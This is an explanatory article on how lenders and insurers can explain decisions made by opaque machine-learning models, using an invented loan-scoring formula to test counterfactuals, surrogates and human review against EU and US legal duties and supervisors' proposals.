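# Human review, counterfactual explanations and surrogate models as substitutes for explaining an opaque machine-learning decision

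## Why some model decisions cannot be explained

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a payout, a job or a benefit. A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes until the program's outputs fit the recorded results of past cases. Some models are simple enough for people to read, but others are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output even with full access to the code and the parameters. Organisations often choose an opaque model because it predicts better, but their staff may then be unable to explain why someone was turned down.

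Regulators and researchers have proposed three substitutes for explaining an opaque model's decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate the opaque model's outputs, either for all inputs or only for inputs similar to those of one case. In human review, a person with the power to change the decision reviews it before or after it takes effect.

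### How a model reaches a decision

Credit scoring is a good example because the result is a plain yes or no. In 2025 the European Central Bank and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models built from decision trees to score credit. People usually made the final decision with the model's support, but the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans.

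A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the debt is above 8,000 euros or the job is less than a year old, that ends in a number. A single tree is easy to follow. Credit models more often use a gradient-boosted ensemble, a collection of many small trees, often hundreds. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to correct the earlier trees' errors. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) counts XGBoost, a widely used program of this kind, among the best-performing black-box models for credit scoring.

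To score a case, the program runs the same inputs through every tree and adds up the results. XGBoost then puts a patient in one class if the sum is positive and in the other if it is negative (Peixoto Chagas et al., 2026, *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*). *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) gives a toy example with two trees that classify iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. One flower gets −3 from the first tree and −2 from the second, so its total of −5 puts it in the negative class. The size of the total also serves as a measure of the model's confidence. A lender can choose a cut-off other than zero and grant loans to applicants who score above it.

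A neural network instead computes its score in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the score.

### An example loan model

The following invented loan model is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are income I and debt D, both in thousands of euros, and M, the number of months the applicant has spent in their current job, capped at 24.

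Score = I − 2D + 0.5M, less 15 if I is above 45 and M is below 12.

The lender grants a loan at a score of 30 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and six months in the job. The applicant's score is 40 − 20 + 3 = 23, so the lender refuses the loan.

The lender's staff and the applicant cannot see the formula; they can only enter values and look at the output. A real model with three inputs and one exception would not count as opaque, so hiding the formula stands in for the complexity of a real ensemble. The reader can see the formula and can therefore check any account of the refusal against what produced it.

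Even in this formula, the effect of income on the score depends on time in the job, because the deduction depends on both. A rise in income from 45 to 46 adds one point for somebody two years into a job, but for somebody six months in, it also triggers the fifteen-point deduction. Boosted trees can contain a great many dependencies like this. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person has drawn, whose relationship to default risk can vary with payment history and the age of the credit file.

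### Why open code does not help much

The code that runs a tree ensemble is much the same for a loan model as for a flower sorter. The models differ in their parameters, which form a very long list of thresholds and other numbers. A patient person could read them all and trace one applicant through every tree to the right sum, but the trace would not give a shorter statement that also held for the next applicant.

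*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* describes three measures that boosted-tree software provides for each input: gain, which measures how much the input improved the model's accuracy; cover, which reflects how many cases its splits affected; and frequency, which counts its splits. All three summarize the model across all cases, so they are the same for every refused applicant. They also don't show whether the predictions would change much without a given input.

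In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved theorems that make precise the common impression that ensembles are hard to interpret. They studied how much computation it takes to answer several precise questions about a single output. One question is whether a given set of inputs is a "sufficient reason", meaning that if those inputs are fixed, the decision stays the same whatever values the others take. In the loan example, income and time in the job are not a sufficient reason for the refusal, because another applicant with the same income (40) and time in the job (6) but a debt of only 5 scores 33 and gets the loan.

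For a single decision tree, a computer can check a sufficient reason in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the tree. For an ensemble, the problem is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP, which few complexity theorists believe. Two other problems are also tractable for one tree but not for an ensemble: finding the smallest number of inputs whose change could flip the decision, and computing Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a score among the inputs. These problems remain hard for ensembles even when the trees are of constant size, but become tractable when there are only a few trees. With linear models, an ensemble of just two is already intractable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree, and harder still for an ensemble.

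These are worst-case results, so the answer for a particular applicant may still be quick to compute. Peixoto Chagas et al. used XGBoost partly because its trees translate into logical formulas, which allow exact reasoning about a prediction. But according to the theorems, the difficulty comes from the way the trees combine, and better documentation will not remove it.

Large neural networks are even harder to explain. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out that such networks can have more parameters than training examples, and that the parameters interact non-linearly across many layers. Nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. Large language models also draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. Even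 when a developer publishes the weights (the model's parameters), outsiders struggle to assess how the model will behave. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI to score credit, so tree ensembles were the more pressing case for European lending, at least in 2025.

### Complexity, secrecy and lack of expertise

Secrecy, as well as complexity, can make a decision opaque. A lender may keep its formula from applicants, and a supplier may keep its formula from the lender. The 2024 survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms already used AI and that third parties supplied a third of all use cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report from the same survey that half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Suppliers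 may be reluctant to say how a model works or how they trained it. The Bank of England planned a new edition of the survey for 2026. The banks in the ECB's sample mostly built their credit models in-house, so any secrecy there is mainly between the bank and its customers.

Whether a model can be explained depends partly on the reader's expertise. In guidance on managing AI risks, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), gives a property-price formula as an example of a readable model: the price is 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a postcode score. Readers comfortable with formulas can see that an extra room adds 10,000, but others may understand this model no better than a neural network. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, therefore advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to fit the level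 of detail to the audience, which may be the staff who pass a decision on, the people it affects, or outside auditors.

The remedy depends on the cause. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and plain language or training addresses a lack of expertise. Neither does much about complexity, which limits specialists too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. If a bank says its model is too complex to explain when the real obstacle is a contract with the supplier, it could remove that obstacle by renegotiating the contract.

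### Explaining an output and understanding a model

Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not describe the decision process in detail, and according to Singh and colleagues, a few seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reach their results. The confident answers are hard to interpret because the banks were reporting on themselves and had no shared idea of what "explainability" means. A bank that can list how much each input contributed to a score has partly explained it, but may still be unable to predict what the model will do with an unusual applicant.

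Explaining an output means accounting for this one refusal, while understanding the model means knowing how it treats applicants in general, including people who have not yet applied. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call these "local" and "global" explainability, and note that customers mostly need the local kind while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with the global kind. In the loan example, an applicant could have a perfect account of the score of 23 and never learn that the 15-point deduction exists.

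Official sources define explainability and interpretability inconsistently. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how its inner workings led to it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, reverses the two, so that explainability concerns "how" and interpretability concerns "why". The EDPS uses the terms as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do, and separates both from transparency, which it treats as the duty to inform the people whose data a system processes. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and uses explainability as the umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. A supplier's assurance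 that its model is "explainable" therefore means little until the buyer knows which definition the supplier is using.

Under any of these definitions, the explanation of an opaque model must come from something other than reading the model. In a post-hoc explanation, a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. The weakness of such an explanation is its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Policy* that an explanation must be both true to the model's process and understandable to a person. The three run an AI company and criticize post-hoc methods, but they report broad academic agreement on this requirement.

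An explanation can easily be understandable without being faithful. Suppose a clerk tells the refused applicant that the lender marks down people who have been in their job for less than a year. This is clear and plausible, and the formula does contain such a rule, but the rule applies only to incomes above 45 and took nothing off this applicant's score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the known limitations of current techniques that an explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision and that a misleading explanation can still look plausible. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* describes one symptom: a method may identify certain inputs as relevant even though other cases that match the explanation get a different prediction. In Bassan and colleagues' terms, those inputs are not a sufficient reason.

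A decision can also have more than one faithful explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* examines a common method of finding the main reason for a refusal, which compares the applicant with people who passed and divides the gap in scores among the inputs. When the comparison group consisted of passing applicants with more similar histories of late payment, revolving credit (card balances and the like) became the largest contribution, even though the applicant's record and the model had not changed.

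The loan model behaves in the same way. One successful applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 3 and 12 months in the job, and scores 40, which is 17 points more than the refused applicant. Debt accounts for 14 of those points and time in the job for 3. Another successful applicant has an income of 44, a debt of 9 and 24 months in the job, and scores 38. This gap is 15 points, of which time in the job accounts for 9, income for 4 and debt for 2. Both calculations are correct and use the true formula, but the main reason for the refusal is debt in the first comparison and a short time in the job in the second.

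### Four questions for a substitute

People also want explanations for purposes that have little to do with how the score was produced. The ICO says that a person who knows the reasons behind a decision can challenge it, or change their behaviour to get a better result in future. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) finds that the US rule requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit is meant to educate consumers and discourage discrimination. Purposes like these suggest four questions to ask about a counterfactual, a surrogate or a reviewer.

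1. *What drove this output?* For the refused applicant, the full answer is 40 − 20 + 3 against a threshold of 30, with no deduction.
2. *Was the decision right?* The arithmetic cannot settle this. If the lender's file shows a debt of 10 and the applicant really owes 6, the score should have been 31 and the lender should have granted the loan. A faithful explanation of the 23 would faithfully explain a mistake. And even with correct inputs, the applicant might have repaid without trouble.
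3. *What can the person do next?* This depends on the applicant's life as much as on the formula. Some people can pay down a debt within months; nobody can hurry the time they have spent in a job.
4. *Is the model sound in general?* An applicant six months into a job loses 14 points by earning 46 instead of 45. Training could produce such a rule from a handful of past borrowers who happened to default, and a lender would want to know about it. The refusal of somebody who earns 40 offers no clue that it is there.

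## What the law requires a refused person to be told

Refused applicants have a legal right to reasons in both the European Union and the United States, but what they must be told differs. EU law has three overlapping rights to information about automated decisions, and courts are still working out how much detail each one requires. US law has an older duty, specific to credit, to state the main reasons for a refusal. Neither system has an exception for models that are too complex to follow.

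### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. It did so because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

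Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a final decision, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor properly explained why it could not. CK sought to enforce that decision before the Vienna administrative court, which in February 2022 asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, exactly what the company had to provide. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

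According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires the controller, meaning the organisation responsible for the data processing, to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The person must be able to understand from this description which of their personal data the controller used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Many applicants would not understand the formula in the loan example, even though it would fit on one line of a letter.

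The Court added that it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the lender might tell the refused applicant that a debt of 6,500 euros instead of 10,000 would have brought the score to exactly 30. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not go so far as to say that lenders could send nothing else, though they may be tempted to read it that way. The sentence about debt also leaves out income and time in the job, which the model used too, so the applicant would not learn from it alone which data went into the decision.

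The words "actually applied" are the hardest part to satisfy with an opaque model, because they in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the model. A lender can easily list the inputs but may be unable to describe how the model used them. If it describes a surrogate model instead, it gives the surrogate's procedure rather than that of the model that made the decision. The dispute with Dun & Bradstreet was mainly about secrecy, and the ruling is easier to apply to a company that refuses to explain its model than to one that is unable to.

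Under the ruling, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake; datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the provision at issue as Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act. The Court of Justice leaves the dispute itself to the national court, but its interpretation of EU law binds other national courts that face a similar issue. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade association for financial service providers to draw attention to it.

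### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR ties this right to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way (Noguera, 2024, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). Credit agencies seemed to fall outside it because an agency could argue that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that its staff had been involved and that it did not know how the agency had calculated the number.

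The Court of Justice dealt with this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit information to banks and other clients. Individuals had challenged a data protection commissioner's refusal to act against SCHUFA's scoring (SCL, *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*, 2023). The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the test is whether the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

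If the lender in the loan example buys its scores from an agency and a clerk refuses everyone who scores below 30, the agency has taken the decision in the GDPR's sense and owes the applicant the explanation. If the clerk reads each file and regularly lends to people who score 25, it is much less clear whether the agency has taken the decision, because no numerical threshold defines when a lender relies "strongly" on a score.

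Lawyers also disputed for years whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. Its binding articles refer only to information about the logic involved. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The recital also mentions a right to human intervention, and the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted it in the SCHUFA judgment. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted companies to disclose the reasons for the individual result as well.

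After C-203/22, it is hard to maintain that the law requires only aggregate information. Aggregate weights are the same for every applicant, so they cannot show CK how CK's data was used. Górski also concludes from the national cases that the person need not receive enough detail to recalculate the score, and this conclusion fits the ruling better.

### Three European rights compared

Two newer laws add rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems. Article 18(8) of the second Consumer Credit Directive covers checks on whether a consumer can afford a loan.

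| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which the recipient draws strongly | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with effects of that kind, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
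| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The lender |
| What the person gets | The logic involved, its significance and the consequences to expect | The part the system played in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | An account of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision |
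| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 under the general timetable, though this is open to argument | 20 November 2026 |

For loans, the directive's low threshold matters most. A bank whose staff make the final decision with a model's support, as was usual in the ECB's workshops, can argue that its decisions are not solely automated and that its staff do not draw strongly on the score. That argument fails under the directive, which requires only some automated processing in the assessment. But the directive covers only consumer credit, so refused tenants and job applicants cannot use it, and a phone customer like CK probably could not either.

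Górski lists several things the "logic" of a system could mean in the directive, including a bare notice that the lender used AI, a list of the inputs, their general effect, their effect in the particular case, and formulas showing how the model turned the inputs into the output. Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because the two use similar words. On that view, the GDPR ruling in C-203/22 should rule out the first and last of these meanings.

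Article 86 focuses more on the decision than on the model. A public agency might satisfy it by explaining that a system ranked the application, that an official confirmed the result, and which facts mattered most, without describing how the system weighed them. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, although *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 therefore matters mainly for other refusals, such as those in hiring or public benefits.

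The starting date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is uncertain. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the main duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III, set out in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved. On a plain reading, then, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

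A job applicant who invokes Article 86 today has a claim that is arguable but not secure. Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk, is in section 1 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus postponed it too. An employer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

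In the United States, a lender that refuses credit or cuts an existing credit line must state its reasons, whatever technology it uses. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements the Act. The fullest official account of how the duty applies to complex models is *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The lender must give specific reasons, which must be the principal ones and accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored".

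Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. Ticking the closest item does not satisfy the rule if the model used something else. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. A notice that cites "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes profession matters because it predicts income. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, so the applicant may learn that their profession counted against them without learning why.

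The official commentary on Regulation B gives example methods a lender can use to pick the principal reasons from a model's inputs. regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) notes that these methods date from 1982 and that the CFPB saw uncertainty about applying them to AI models. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. This suits a scorecard, where each factor has its own points, but even then the main reason can change with the choice of comparison, as the loan example showed.

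Factors that interact are harder to report, because a list of separate factors can't show that the effect of one depends on another. Take somebody with an income of 46, a debt of 5 and six months in the job. The score is 46 − 10 + 3 − 15 = 24, a refusal. "Length of employment" would be an accurate reason, since the 15-point deduction applies only to people with less than a year in their job. Yet with an income of 45, the same person would have avoided the deduction, scored 38 and got the loan.

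A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal relies on a consumer report, and it covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. If the decision-maker used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. It must also identify the company that supplied the report (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A lender that tells an applicant what lowered their credit score must still say why it refused the loan.

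The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from its duty to explain a refusal. It repeated this in a 2023 circular, which covers even models that lenders do not understand well enough to meet their obligations. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The legal duty remains, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no requirements of their own and only interpreted a statute and a regulation that are still in force. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce the law.

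Regulation B changed in 2026, but none of the changes in the CFPB's summary concerns the statement of reasons. The summary, on the bureau's *Regulations and policy* page, describes an April rule that removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, regardless of the lender's intent. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date.

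However, the trade article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026 that restates the duty for machine-learning models. The bureau's page of recent actions lists no such circular, and the number and content are close enough to those of Circular 2022-03 to suggest a mix-up. The safer view is that the duty still has no exception for complexity, but that the regulator no longer has guidance in force that says so.

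Colorado is about to go further than federal law in one respect. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). If the lender's file overstates an applicant's debt, a notice that gives only "too much debt" as the reason may leave the error hidden, but the figure itself would expose it, even to an applicant who doesn't understand the model.

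### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that a refused person is entitled to the reasons that justify the decision, and that the debate about explaining models has missed this. The argument borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of the brain activity behind the ruling. A court that relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should not be able to do the equivalent. A lender that sends out numerical weights formally complies but tells the customer nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

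Legal sources give this position good support. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has endorsed guidelines on automated decisions under which a controller should explain why the categories of data it uses are pertinent. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate. In the loan example, a perfectly faithful explanation would reveal the fifteen-point deduction to an applicant who had lost points to it, whereas a duty to justify would make the lender defend the deduction, which it might be unable to do.

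Górski's evidence that technical explanations confuse people is weaker. It comes largely from studies in which lawyers looked at text with the most influential words highlighted, or at explanations of tax decisions. The lawyers found these explanations foreign to the way they work, but a borrower would find it much easier to understand that a smaller debt would have secured the loan.

Sovrano and colleagues take the opposing view that technical methods can help to meet the legal duty. They agree that the law treats explanations as tools for accountability and for challenging decisions. But they translate the AI Act's requirements into properties that a method can have to varying degrees, including faithfulness and stability (similar cases get similar explanations), and rate common methods from 1 to 5. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gets a 5 for including only features that influenced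 the output, while LIME, which builds a local surrogate model, gets a 2. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, also gets a 5 on that measure but only a 1 for stability. The three researchers judged these ratings from the literature, relative to the other methods on their list. They warn against reading the resulting scores as proof of compliance.

The two positions are closer than Górski's title suggests, since Górski's broad reading of the right includes a technical explanation alongside the legal justification. They disagree mainly about how much the technical explanation contributes. US law focuses almost entirely on the technical explanation, requiring the lender to name the true factor but not to defend it. In the EU, C-203/22 partly supports both positions, because it requires an explanation that enables the person to challenge the decision and describes what the controller actually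 applied.

That second requirement is a serious obstacle to relying on justification alone. The lender in the loan example could write that a debt of 10,000 euros is a quarter of the applicant's income and that prudent lending rules advise against adding to it. The letter would be clear, relevant and easy to dispute, but somebody could have written it without looking at the model. The comparison with judges is weakest here, because lawyers can hold a judge to the stated reasons in the next case, while the model will score the next applicant with the same parameters whatever reasons the lender's letter gave.

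## What regulators accept when a model cannot be explained

Financial supervisors have to decide whether a bank or insurer may use an opaque model, and what it must do if it cannot fully explain the model, before any applicant is refused a loan and has a right to reasons. Some would accept approximate explanations, while others rely on human oversight and technical limits. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a model bought from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose unless the bank using it fully understands it. Most of these positions are guidance or proposals.

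### Several explanations instead of one

In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors, published a detailed case for accepting substitutes, *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. *Managing explanations* reviews six documents from authorities in Canada, Japan, the UAE, the UK and the US on model risk management, meaning the controls a firm uses to limit the harm its models can do. The paper gives its four authors' own views, not the policy of the BIS or of the bodies that set international banking standards.

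Only a couple of the six documents mention explainability explicitly, but many of their requirements imply it. Firms must document a model's logic and limitations, independent validators must check that its design is sound, and many authorities expect directors to understand the model well enough to challenge it. Firms must also apply tighter controls to riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. The demand for explanation is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain, which the authors find "somewhat ironic".

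Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the model's use and on who needs the explanation. The Swiss regulator FINMA, for example, examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

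One proposal is that authorities could require inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative techniques for explaining opaque ones. One technique may not give everyone the information they need about a complex model, so an authority may have to require several. The main candidates are SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. Another option is individual conditional expectation plots, which show how the model's output for one person changes as a single input varies.

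The loan example shows why a lender might need more than one method, since the applicant has little use for a plot of score against income and a validator learns little from a counterfactual. For the refused applicant, neither a counterfactual that names a debt of 6,500 euros nor a division of the 23 points among the inputs would reveal the fifteen-point deduction. But on a plot for the same applicant, the score rises from 23 at an income of 40 to 28 at 45, then drops to 14 at 46, and a validator would want to know why. An average over all applicants could hide much of the drop if most of them had been in their jobs for more than a year.

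The paper lists five limitations of explanation techniques. Explanations can misrepresent the decision, and they can be misleading while looking plausible. They can be unstable, changing drastically after a small change in the input. They may not hold for a wider population. Finally, there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The lack of an accepted measure is a particular problem when a lender uses a suite of methods. If SHAP ranks debt first and LIME ranks time in the job first, the lender has no agreed way to choose between them and could send the applicant whichever explanation is easier to defend. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bordt and others that post-hoc explanations do not work in adversarial settings, because they are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to give unique, truthful reasons. A dispute between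 a lender and a refused applicant is adversarial in this sense. A bank's own validators have less reason to pick a flattering explanation, so a suite of methods is probably more useful to them than to the applicant.

### The proposed waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could sometimes allow a model that falls short of their explainability standards. They argue that complex models may perform better, and that banning them could stop banks and insurers from managing risk effectively and serving customers well. They cite the Dutch central bank and markets regulator, which pointed out in 2024 that AI can estimate credit exposure better than traditional models even when its results are counterintuitive.

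A modest first step, taken from the European Banking Authority, is to make banks avoid unnecessary complexity. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

The waiver would apply only to a model that has a limited explainability gap and performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional ones. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is. The firm would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of the model's stability (some by third parties), continuous monitoring of its outputs, better data governance and human oversight. Circuit breakers could halt the model automatically in extreme situations. If flaws in the model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm might also have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

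Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. In 2001, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was first preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate this, it warned that a "black box" that staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the results. As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or set a stricter minimum for the results.

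To see how the waiver might work, suppose the lender in the loan example could replace its model with the simpler formula I − 2D + 0.5M, which has no deduction. It could then explain every refusal. To keep the existing model, the lender would have to show that the deduction makes predictions of default much better and that the gap in its explanations is limited. If only three applicants in a hundred earn more than 45 and have been in their job for less than a year, the simple formula gives the right score for the other 97. The lender could reasonably call that gap small, even though the formula is wrong by fifteen points for each of the remaining three.

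Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how a supervisor should measure the gap. They acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is complete, so a supervisor would have little basis for deciding whether what is missing is "limited". Performance is easier to measure, so in practice the waiver would probably depend mostly on performance.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the Global Risk Institute noted in 2023 that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. If that is true of credit scoring, few complex models would qualify for a waiver if they were compared fairly with interpretable ones.

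The waiver would also be between a firm and its supervisor, so a lender with one would still owe a refused applicant whatever reasons the law requires. The paper says that existing guidelines on model risk do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect, but should.

### Guardrails and human oversight in insurance

Insurance supervisors had described a similar trade-off two months earlier. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, sets international standards for insurance supervision. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors on applying those standards to AI and creates no new requirements.

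Supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where those outcomes materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. The IAIS offers insurers several ways to do this. They can use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. They can also use a complex model with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, if they document the tools' limitations.

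The IAIS accepts that this may not be enough for some highly complex systems, such as those that combine images, audio, video and text. An insurer might use such a system to assess a claim from photographs of a damaged car and the driver's written account. Where insurers cannot achieve the desired explainability, they should consider "guardrails or human oversight" and document what they adopt. If the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, they could use a simpler model. Insurers should also design systems to fail safely or pass the case to a person when the system's confidence is too low in an unfamiliar situation.

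That advice leaves insurers considerable room, because the IAIS says only that they "could" consider a simpler model. Read literally, the suggestion could apply to almost any opaque system, since every explanation tool has limitations. The IAIS also advises supervisors to judge an insurer's safeguards in combination, so an insurer should not expect a reviewer alone to compensate for an unexplained model.

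The IAIS wants the people who oversee AI systems to be trained in detecting false, biased or unfair outcomes, and to be independent of the people who developed the model. It acknowledges that insurers buy many AI systems from suppliers who give limited access to the code and to the source of the training data, which can weaken oversight. For such cases it suggests measures such as backup systems, mechanical controls on inputs and outputs, and "kill switches" that stop the system under set conditions. These measures can contain a fault, but they do not help the overseer judge whether the system was right to reject a particular claim.

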